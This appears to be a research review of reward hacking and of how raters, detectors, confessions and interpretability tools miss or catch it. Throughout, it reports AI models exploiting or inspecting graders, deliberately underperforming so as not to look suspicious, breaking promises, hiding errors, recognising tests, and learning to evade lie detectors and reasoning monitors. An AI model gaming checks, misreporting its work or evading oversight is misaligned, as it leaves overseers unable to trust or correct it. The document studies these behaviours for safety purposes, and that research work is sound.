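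A rough calculation shows how large a gap ordinary errors could produce. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it will pass about 86% of tests that combine three features (0.95³), a gap of nine points without any gaming. At 99% per feature the gap is only two points, so small faults within features can't explain a gap of 43 points when visible scores are close to perfect. The remaining faults must lie mostly in how the features work together, which the visible tests never checked. An agent could produce those faults by exploiting the tests, or by stopping once everything passes, as many programmers do.

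*Countdown-Code* (2026) takes a stricter view: passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor looks for code that copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that couldn't work in general. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several ways of detecting reward hacking in an environment where agents could edit the test files. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little. The researchers saw explicit reward hacking by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

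Code that closely follows the visible tests can have an innocent explanation, because tests partly describe what the user wants. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that shaped its calculation around the settings in the visible tests while repairing a date library. The calculation might fail under other settings, but it could also be a reasonable guess at what the maintainers intended. The paper classifies this separately from patches where the agent's reasoning mentions hidden tests or the grader.

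### Reasoning about the grader

Reasoning of that kind is common in some settings. Højmark and colleagues examined two *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved partway through training) from a run in the o3 line that taught capabilities without safety training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% they took such an action without mentioning the grader. In up to a third of samples on these tests, the checkpoints looked for the grader, for example by opening the grading script.

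An agent can also try to see tests that its developers have hidden from it. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. A hidden test measures what the rater would otherwise miss only if the agent can't find out what the test contains.

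Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reward agent would normally take the perfect score. Accepting a lower one makes sense for an agent that seeks approval, or for a reward agent that expects a suspicious reviewer to cancel the result. The behaviour is hard to explain if the model is an intended-value agent, although one incident is weak evidence of its usual motives.

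Mentioning the grader is much weaker evidence than this. A good programmer thinks about tests, and a user who asks for code that passes a test suite wants the model to think about them too. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect why it acted. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of grading in about 24% of Fable 5's training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, but put actively exploitative awareness at 6%.

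Anthropic did more than count mentions. Højmark and colleagues report that when its researchers altered Fable 5's internal activity to suppress its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation's effect on behaviour might still be harmless, such as leading the model to format an answer the way a grader expects.

OpenAI defines *metagaming* as any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. In *oversight gaming*, the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what a test was meant to measure. OpenAI found that written metagaming rose slightly during GPT-6 Astra's training. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra showed more of both behaviours on some tests and less on others.

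Astra may have done well on tests of false reporting partly because it recognised them as tests. A model that recognises a disabled search tool as a test may admit the problem for that reason alone. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found that it voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. For other misconduct, test awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found that Astra committed 53% fewer serious violations, such as deleting data without permission, than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned a test. Astra could still have recognised a test without saying so in writing, and OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

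### When the grader and the user disagree

The most direct way to find out whether a model follows users' or graders' wishes is to test it where the two conflict. Putting the conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may treat it as a test. Højmark and colleagues saw one model side with users because, it reasoned, graders would reward it for doing so. It made the choice an intended-value agent would make, but did so to satisfy the graders.

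They therefore changed what the model believed before the test began. A language model wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and papers describing a world in which, say, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't simply imitate them. The measure is

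$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{user wants the opposite}) - R(\text{user wants } f,\ \text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where *R* is how often the model's code has feature *f*. If double quotes appear in 80% of programs in the first world and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap, and one with a fixed habit would have a gap of zero.

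The experiment includes a second party because a model may reasonably treat the grader's preferences as evidence of the user's. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that a fictional EU law required, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law.

The researchers applied the method to successive checkpoints of the o3 run, using three aspects of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or the EU. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. So reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to every authority it had read about.

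Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
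|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high at the early checkpoint and about 68 times as high at the late one. The gap also grew from small to large during training in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

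The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its word, even though the leadership in that world wanted the task finished. A model that followed its developers would have done the reverse, and one that valued honesty for itself would have kept its promises in both worlds. For this checkpoint and this task, the result is good evidence against the intended aim and against a fixed habit.

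Like the definition of reward-seeking behind it, the experiment can't separate approval from reward, or an end in itself from a means.

Højmark and colleagues matched the documents on the two sides for length, tone and variety, but they can't exclude the possibility that some other difference made the grader's wishes more persuasive and so produced the effect. To check the method on models with known leanings, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each one. It also responded to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat on programming tasks. On one style choice, that model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, showed a much smaller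 change.

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates can't be used as estimates for the released o3. The experiment also varied what the grader rewards, not what it can see. Its documents described agents that finished blocked tasks by secretly breaking a rule, which is close to the hidden backup fault. But a direct test of that case would keep the grader's preferences fixed and change only whether the model believes the grader will find out.

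## Can training correct for what the rater did not see?

When a rater approves a faulty program that looks correct, ordinary training credits the approval to the faulty program, although the rater meant to approve a correct one. A learning algorithm with information about the rater's beliefs could instead credit the approval to the program the rater imagined. Lang and Forré apply this idea to the 2017 robot hand. If the algorithm is told that a rater thought the hand was grasping the ball, it can use a favourable rating as evidence that the rater values grasping, and reward real grasps from then on.

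To correct for what raters did not see, the learner would need information about what each rater saw and believed, but not better cameras or more careful raters. Even that information may not be enough to infer what the rater values.

### What ratings leave open

Suppose a rater can never tell two events apart and thinks them equally likely, and the ratings show that their average value is 4. The events could be worth 4 each, or 10 and −2, or −96 and 104. More ratings would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't reveal what each event is worth.

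Lang and colleagues turn this into a general result, Theorem 5.2. They assume that the learner has unlimited comparisons and knows the rater's belief for every observation. A candidate return function $\tilde{G}$ then fits all the ratings exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

Here $G$ is the true return function and $c$ is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. $\mathbf{B}$ is the table of the rater's beliefs, which turns the values of episodes into the average value of each observation. Its *kernel*, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the episodes' values that leaves all those averages unchanged, such as adding 6 to one of the two look-alike events and subtracting 6 from the other. $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of single states to give the return of each episode. Its *image*, $\operatorname{im}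 \mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains every return function that some choice of state rewards could produce. The overlap of the two, called the *ambiguity*, contains the differences between possible return functions that no rating could reveal.

The proof inverts the S-shaped choice curve to show that two return functions predict the same choices only if their average values differ by the same constant for every observation. Once that constant is subtracted, the difference between the two functions must lie in the kernel.

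Correcting for what the rater did not see depends heavily on the restriction to sums of state rewards. The CUDA example has eight possible episodes, counting those where the assistant tries CUDA before the driver, but only five different logs, so the ratings give at most five numbers for eight unknown values. Under the restriction, episodes that contain the same state share that state's reward, and these connections may provide the missing equations.

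### Two installation logs

In the NumPy example, a log that doesn't mention NumPy may mean that the assistant installed NumPy quietly or stopped after installing Python. The learner can still find the value of stopping from other episodes, which the rater sees clearly. A failed NumPy installation always appears in the log, whether or not Python was installed. The learner compares episodes where NumPy failed and Python wasn't installed with episodes where the assistant did nothing, and finds that a failure lowers the value by 1. It then adds 1 to the value of an episode where Python was installed and NumPy failed, which gives the value of having only Python.

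We again set that value to 0. A rater who thinks a quiet success is 10% likely will value the ambiguous log at 0.5, so a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5. A rater who thinks it is 90% likely will value the log at 4.5, and 4.5/0.9 is also 5. A learner that has the raters' beliefs as input can calculate the correct value from either rater's valuation.

The CUDA example still has a dangerous ambiguity. A successful installation produces no errors, so its log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Both kinds of success are really worth 11, but if the rater thinks them equally likely, the learner can infer only their average from the ratings. It could therefore conclude that an open success is worth 10 and a success with errors suppressed is worth 12. With an even chance of success and r = 1, open logging would then seem to be worth 3 and suppressing errors 3.5, so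 the learner would suppress errors. Any shift of more than half a point is enough. Similarly, if the rater is equally suspicious of an empty log and one that mentions only the driver, the learner could overvalue stopping and undervalue a hidden failure, or the reverse.

Lang and colleagues describe two hidden events that look alike but that a learner can tell apart because they tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose the log goes blank during either event. The rater thinks a one-step blank is 80% likely to be event X and 20% likely to be event Y, but thinks the two are equally likely when the blank lasts two steps. If the short blank is worth 2 and the long one is worth 7 in total, X must be worth 1 per step and Y 6.

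Random errors in what the rater sees can also be easier to correct than a permanent blind spot. In another of their examples, two actions are worth −1 and 2, and the rater mistakes each for the other one time in three. Knowing this, the rater prefers the better action only about 58% of the time. A learner that doesn't account for the errors would infer that the actions differ by about 0.3, but one that knows the error rate can recover the true difference of 3.

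### When the correction makes things worse

Accounting for the rater's beliefs, even accurately, can lead to a worse policy than ordinary training. Suppose actions A and B look alike to the rater and are worth 1 each, while C looks different and is worth 2. Ordinary training correctly selects C. A learner that accounts for the rater's beliefs might instead assign 5 to A and −3 to B. If the rater thinks A and B are equally likely, these values fit the ratings just as well, because they still average 1. The learner would then choose A. The ratings alone can't prevent this, however bad A really is.

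A cautious learner could avoid any action whose value the ratings do not determine. It would choose C here, but it would also pass up an excellent action that resembled a terrible one. Lang and colleagues leave finding a good rule to future research.

They did test the basic correction on the two installation examples, using simulated raters. The corrected learner predicted each choice from the average return of the episodes the rater thought possible, and they gave it the rater's exact beliefs. The numbers in brackets are true returns, with r = 1:

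| Example | Rater's belief | Ordinary learner | Corrected learner | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% sure that a silent log hides a failure | suppresses errors (3) | suppresses errors (3) | 3.5 |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure | tries CUDA openly (−2.5) | stops (1) | 1 |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% sure that a silent log hides a success | stops (0) | installs quietly (2) | 2 |
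| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% sure that a silent log hides a success | writes a detailed log (1.5) | installs quietly (2) | 2 |

The corrected learner found the best policy in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute its success with CUDA to luck, because many reward functions fitted the ratings there. In all ten runs, training happened to settle on one that favoured stopping. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy successes.

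In all three successes, the rater would rate the corrected learner's policy lower than the ordinary learner's, so a developer who compared the two by rating would reject the better one.

### How accurate must the beliefs be?

No developer will know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The factor of proportionality depends on the situation and can be large when the ratings barely distinguish between different return functions.

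In the NumPy example, a ten-point error in the learner's assumption about the rater's belief can change the learner's choice. If the rater thinks a quiet success is 10% likely and values the silent log at 0.5, a learner that assumes 20% infers that a quiet success is worth 2.5 instead of 5, and it goes back to writing detailed logs. It chooses correctly only if its assumed figure is below 12.5%. The same size of error does no harm when the rater's true belief is 90% and the learner assumes 80%, because the learner infers a value of about 5.6 and still installs NumPy quietly.

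The learner also needs an accurate model of how people choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which differences in *regret* predicted people's choices better than differences in total reward. Regret is roughly how far someone's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A sensible attempt to install CUDA that fails through bad luck has low total reward but little regret. If raters judge it by regret, a learner that models them as judging by total reward will misinterpret their ratings, even if its model of their beliefs is exactly right.

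### Beliefs about features

Real tasks can unfold in far too many ways for anyone to list a rater's belief about each one. Lang and Forré's version of the model shortens the list by having raters judge features, such as whether a program works. The learner uses the ratings and the features the rater believes are present to work out how much the rater values each feature, then applies those values to the features that are actually present.

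Say a programmer cares about whether code works and whether it has a security flaw. If every flaw is too subtle for them to notice, their ratings won't show how much they mind flaws. Now add a few programs with obvious flaws. If a working program gets a value of 10 and one with an obvious flaw gets −10, a flaw must lower the value by 20. A learner that can detect the subtle flaws can then subtract 20 for each one, even though the programmer praised the code containing them.

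Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds if adding, subtracting and scaling the feature combinations the rater believed in can produce every combination that could really occur. The rater can therefore be wrong about flaws hidden in some programs, as long as they recognise flaws in some others.

Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a capable AI model instead. Interpretability researchers already use sparse autoencoders to translate such representations into features that people can understand. It is enough for each human feature to be a weighted sum of these substitute features, provided the same weights work for what happened and for what the rater believes happened. The substitute model then *covers* the human one, meaning that it can represent every set of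 values and ratings that the human one allows. If it is also complete, the learner can use it to recover the true return function.

Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. A longer list of features is more likely to cover everything people care about, but it gives the learner more values to infer from the same ratings. One of the extra features might be "a person would approve of this". A learner that put all its weight on that feature could fit the ratings perfectly and go back to rewarding whatever looks good, like the evaluation simulator in the diamond vault.

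Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical. It suggests experiments, but no later test of the proposal has been found. The closest work from 2026 studies a different gap. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider a learner that can't see part of the world, such as a user's goals, and must infer it from text or clicks. They prove that some of the error in the learned reward shrinks with more comparisons. More comparisons don't remove the error that comes from the learner's mistaken model of the hidden state.

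Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on that second part depends on α, which measures how much earlier errors carry over into later beliefs. At α = 0.5, errors can build up to twice the bound for a single step, and at 0.9 to ten times. The guarantee requires α to be below 1, so the hidden state has to change often enough for its past to stop mattering. A failed installation that stays hidden for the whole episode doesn't meet this condition. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show whether anyone can model real raters' beliefs accurately enough.

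### Finding out what raters believe

Ratings alone often can't separate a rater's beliefs from their values. In the CUDA example, the silent log has an apparent return of 1 − p_H(5 + r). A rater who is 50% suspicious (p_H = 0.5) and sets the extra penalty for concealment at r = 1 values the log at −2, and so does a rater who is 25% suspicious and sets r at 7. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner can't infer both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions.

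Developers could ask raters what they think happened. Different raters would probably give different answers, which can help if the developers know what each rater believes. Suppose two raters have the same values, but one thinks a successful CUDA log is 20% likely to involve suppressed errors and the other thinks it is 80% likely. Their ratings give the learner two different weighted averages of the value of a success with suppressed errors and the value of one without, which is enough to work out both. If the raters might also have different values, the learner cannot determine whether a difference in their ratings comes from what they believe or from what they want.

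Beliefs also change as people get used to an AI. Suppose a CUDA rater at first thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure, but after months of clean logs puts the chance at only 10%. With r = 1, the silent log is now worth 0.4 to them. A learner that still assumes 50%, and knows that stopping is worth 1, will infer that a hidden failure is worth −0.2 rather than −5. Because a visible failure is worth −4, the learner will start hiding errors. Developers would have to keep measuring beliefs throughout training, and the measurements might change those beliefs, as priming did in the study by Dandekar and colleagues.

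A rater may also have no belief about the hidden fact. Someone who has never imagined that an installation assistant might copy their passwords will give the same ratings however much they would mind. A model of their beliefs gives the copying a probability of zero, so developers can't use it to infer from the ratings how much the person would mind. Lang and Forré's framework allows developers to show raters simulated situations, including ones where the copying is obvious, and this would reveal how much they mind, but developers would have to think of the possibility first.

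## Can raters be given better evidence?

Someone who never imagined that an installation assistant might copy their passwords will probably object once they learn that it did. Developers can therefore try to give raters more evidence, instead of estimating afterwards what the ratings would have been if raters had known more. The extra evidence could come from a detector, a more expensive rater or the system's own account of what it did. Any of these sources can be wrong, and training on their evidence may teach the system to make that evidence misleading.

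### Several measurements of one hidden fact

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a code version of ARC's diamond vault. The vault is a Python list that starts out containing a "Diamond" object. After code for a protector and a robber runs, three measurements record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed contents include a diamond. In one example, the diamond is gone but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has also changed the vault so that it reports full shine and prints "Diamond" whatever it holds, so all three measurements look as they would if the diamond were still there.

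This is sensor tampering, and the benchmark tests whether a detector can find it without anyone labelling the fakes. The detector gets a *trusted* set of simple examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* set, where they may not. Developers might be in this position if they understood what an AI did while it was imitating people but no longer did once reinforcement learning began. The untrusted diamond set has 20,000 examples. The measurements all look right in 10,000 of them, but the diamond is missing in 2,000 of those.

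The other three datasets have the same structure. The language model GPT-4 supplied many of the measurements and hidden facts because checking them in the real world would have cost too much.

| Dataset | Hidden fact | Measurements | How the detectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | the diamond is still in the list | shine, hardness, printed contents | four techniques beat the simple baselines |
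| Generated stories | the AI in the story reaches its profit target | the bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | the best was far from perfect |
| Text properties | a text meets a stated condition | a rewritten text has happy emotions, predictions, a film reference | the best beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | a program is right | 5 to 10 test results | no technique closed much of the gap |

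The score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Suppose a detector gives three real successes scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives two fakes 0.6 and 0.2. The real success scores higher in five of the six pairs of one real success and one fake, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Roger and colleagues set the ceiling by training a detector on the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

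A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most of a detector's alarms are correct. On the diamond data, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real successes would flag 1,800 fakes and 800 real successes, so 69% of its alarms would be correct. If only 1 in 100 apparent successes were fake, 8% of its alarms would be correct.

Most of the detectors used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. One probe then learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, on the theory that somebody had fooled only some of the sensors. It did best on the stories. Another learned to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes would look stranger than unfamiliar real successes. A probe trained only on trusted stories had an AUROC below 0.5,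 meaning it usually ranked the fake above the real success.

On the diamond data, the best detectors fell well short of the ceiling according to the paper's text, but came close to it according to its summary table. The result for programs is clearer. Detection scores were low, which Roger and colleagues attribute to the model being poor at predicting the tests, with an AUROC of 0.77 for single tests against 0.97 for the vault's measurements. A probe can only use information the model has computed, so it won't reveal a bug the model failed to detect.

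Two years later, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many ways of flagging cases where a model's internal activity differs from what it was in training. This is related to, but simpler than, ARC's test for whether the diamond looks safe for the normal reason. Detectors separated the cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

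People and GPT-4 wrote the fakes in the 2023 benchmark, and no AI was rewarded for getting past the detector. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work against a system whose reward depends on getting past it.

### Where to spend an expensive rating

Instead of using detectors, a developer could pay for raters who see everything. A security engineer given a day will find flaws that a contractor would miss in ten minutes, but the developer can afford far fewer of the engineer's ratings, and so has to choose between a few good ratings and many poor ones.

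For a single quantity, such as how good one type of answer is, the average squared error of an estimate from $n$ ratings is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the error that all the raters share and $\sigma$ measures their random disagreement. Say a cheap rating costs \$1 and is too favourable by 0.5 on average because the rater can't see the flaws. An expensive one costs \$20 and has no such bias. Set σ at 1 for both. With \$40, the cheap ratings give an error of 0.275 and the expensive ones 0.5. With \$200, the figures are 0.255 and 0.1. The cheap ratings win below \$76 and lose above it, because no amount of money takes their error below 0.25.

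Developers can also combine cheap and expensive ratings. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a scheme in which developers train a lie detector on expensive ratings of a small sample. The detector then checks everything else, and an expensive rater reviews whatever it flags. Cheap raters are still useful because they can tell a better honest answer from a worse one.

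The detector could greatly reduce the number of answers raters must review to find lies. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are lies, and the detector catches 90% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Reviewing the 990 flagged answers would find 900 lies, while reviewing 990 answers at random would find about 99. Training the detector requires expensive labels, which covered 5% of the data in the experiments, but even counting those, raters would find far more lies per answer reviewed. This calculation assumes that the model keeps lying in the same way, but training may change its behavior.

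### When a lie detector teaches honesty

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, an AI running an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one says the system has been working normally.

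The lie detector was a probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Simulated raters valued an honest answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1, so they would choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The best possible policy is still to tell lies that the detector misses.

Now take a model that lies without regard to the detector. If the detector catches a share $p$ of its lies, lying earns on average

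$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

which beats the 1 for honesty only if $p$ is below one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should be enough to make such a model honest. It wasn't nearly enough in the experiment. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model tries out several answers to each prompt, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers once the detector's catch rate fell below about 75%. So the model hadn't just learned to lie more. It had found the kinds of lie that the detector misses.

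DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never tries out answers of its own, gave much more honest models. These are the results for three of the trained models, each on 100 prompts:

| Training algorithm | Lies the detector catches | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The other thing that mattered was how strongly training held the model to its starting point. The GRPO objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from an earlier, honest version of the model:

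$$R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

$R$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the earlier version's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a high β reduced deception towards zero, while a β below 0.05 gave roughly 90% undetected lies. At a very low β, the model opened every answer with the same odd formula about responding with caution and "initial reports". When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference, probably because too few lies went undetected for the reward model to learn what they had in common.

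Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, an algorithm that explores little, and a strong tie to an honest model. Developers may not want to do all three. Algorithms that explore more tend to produce more capable models, and developers have trained reasoning models with ever lower values of β, which weakens the tie.

It is also unclear how the results carry over to larger models. Detectors get more accurate as models grow, but a larger reward model may learn from fewer examples which lies succeed. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a more powerful reward model, deception generally rose. They used one dataset, simulated raters, and models that already had some honesty training. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the conversation's context. EleutherAI, a research group, tried hundreds of detector variants in a competition on more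 than 30 datasets and still calls AI lie detection a very new field.

### Asking for a confession

A model that took a shortcut often already has the evidence the rater is missing, so the rater could ask for it. But ordinary rewards may only produce the answer the rater expects, as the example of the diamond in the vault showed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to give this evidence in a separate confession. The confession lists the instructions the original reply should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the original reply.

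Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), liken confessions to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep what it earned by misbehaving. In the backup example, hiding the fault scores 9 and repairing it scores 6. If an honest confession earns 1 more point, hiding the fault and then confessing scores 10, against 7 for an honest repair. The scheme removes the model's reason to lie about faults afterwards, but does not reduce its incentive to hide them in the first place.

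OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way. One test asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote an incorrect word count after each sentence, but its confession stated that the letter hadn't met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them half the time and 44% if it broke them one time in ten. The average alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth, though OpenAI describes the model as very likely to confess when it misbehaves.

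The judge of a confession usually can't see what happened either, since developers who knew that the model had broken a rule could simply penalise it. Training might therefore be expected to teach the model to write confessions that merely sound honest. OpenAI argues that it doesn't because a true account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a consistent invented one. It tested this by using a weak judge to train both the replies and the confessions. The model learned to write replies that the weak judge rated as more accurate and a stronger evaluator rated as less accurate. Its confessions instead became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations.

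This result is encouraging, but the experiment was small, and the assumption could fail for a system that is good at invention or that also optimizes for reward in later episodes.

According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A model may also be unable to describe something that clearly affected it. In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered the output of 19 models while the models were still writing it. All 19 then assigned the text lower probabilities, but almost none reported that anyone had interfered. Some repaired the text without comment, and those that mentioned the oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. The experiment suggests that a sincere report can leave out things that are measurable inside the model, though it didn't involve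 confession training, which might help.

### Reading internal activity

Developers can look for those things directly. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, before it produces more text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild it.

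The translations have revealed things that the models didn't write. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, they showed it considering how to avoid detection. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the translations showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

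In a harder test, Anthropic used a small Claude model it had trained to have a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI investigator had to name the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the translations and in fewer than 3% with other tools. The translations helped, but an investigator that fails at least 85% of the time can't certify that a model has no hidden motivation.

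The translations can also be false. One reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in a conversation that didn't contain it. Anyone can check an invented quotation against the transcript, but an invented thought is much harder to rule out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could come to use words to mean something other than what a person would take them to mean. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many translations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation it reads.

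Another method is to change the model's activations and observe how it behaves. The 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the model was recognising the tests. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being evaluated, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

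Anthropic now puts much of its interpretability work into uses like these. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to seek a full account of how networks work, but now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Translating models' internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

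### Training on the evidence or only checking with it

Every remedy here gets harder to trust once the model's reward depends on it. The lie detector that caught 57% of lies in the original data caught almost none of the lies told by the model trained against it. Cundy and Gleave report a similar result from Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to write reasoning that didn't trigger the monitor. Friedl and colleagues showed that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest model, however accurate the feedback is in training.

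Confessions would probably become less honest too if developers punished what the model admits. Suppose that in the backup example they took 5 points off for a confessed cover-up. A model that hid the fault and confessed would then score 5, while one that hid it and denied doing so would score 9, even if the judge recognized the denial as false and gave it no points. To avoid this, OpenAI keeps the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the task.

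The alternative is to keep the evidence out of the reward, like the readings of the vault's hidden sensors, and use it only to check the trained model. A lie detector may still catch a model that has learned to evade it. Many lies from Cundy and Gleave's deceptive GRPO model scored just below the detector's threshold, but still far higher than truthful answers. Lowering the threshold after training would have caught them, but would also have caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also advise keeping another monitor that isn't used for labelling.

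Checking a model doesn't stop flawed ratings from shaping it. If a check shows that an assistant hides failed installations, the developers have to respond, and most of their options let some information from the check back into training. Discarding the model and trying again lets in the least. Choosing the best of eight versions by their results on a check gives the check about as much influence as three yes-or-no answers, whereas a reward scores every answer in training. The influence of checks still adds up over many rounds, as it did in the vault.

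Developers can often make better use of a bad result by fixing the rating that caused it. If a model's confessions show that it invents answers about missing charts, its developers can stop giving credit for lucky guesses. This removes the model's reason to invent answers without penalising it for confessing. It works only if people can find the faulty rating and know how to fix it.

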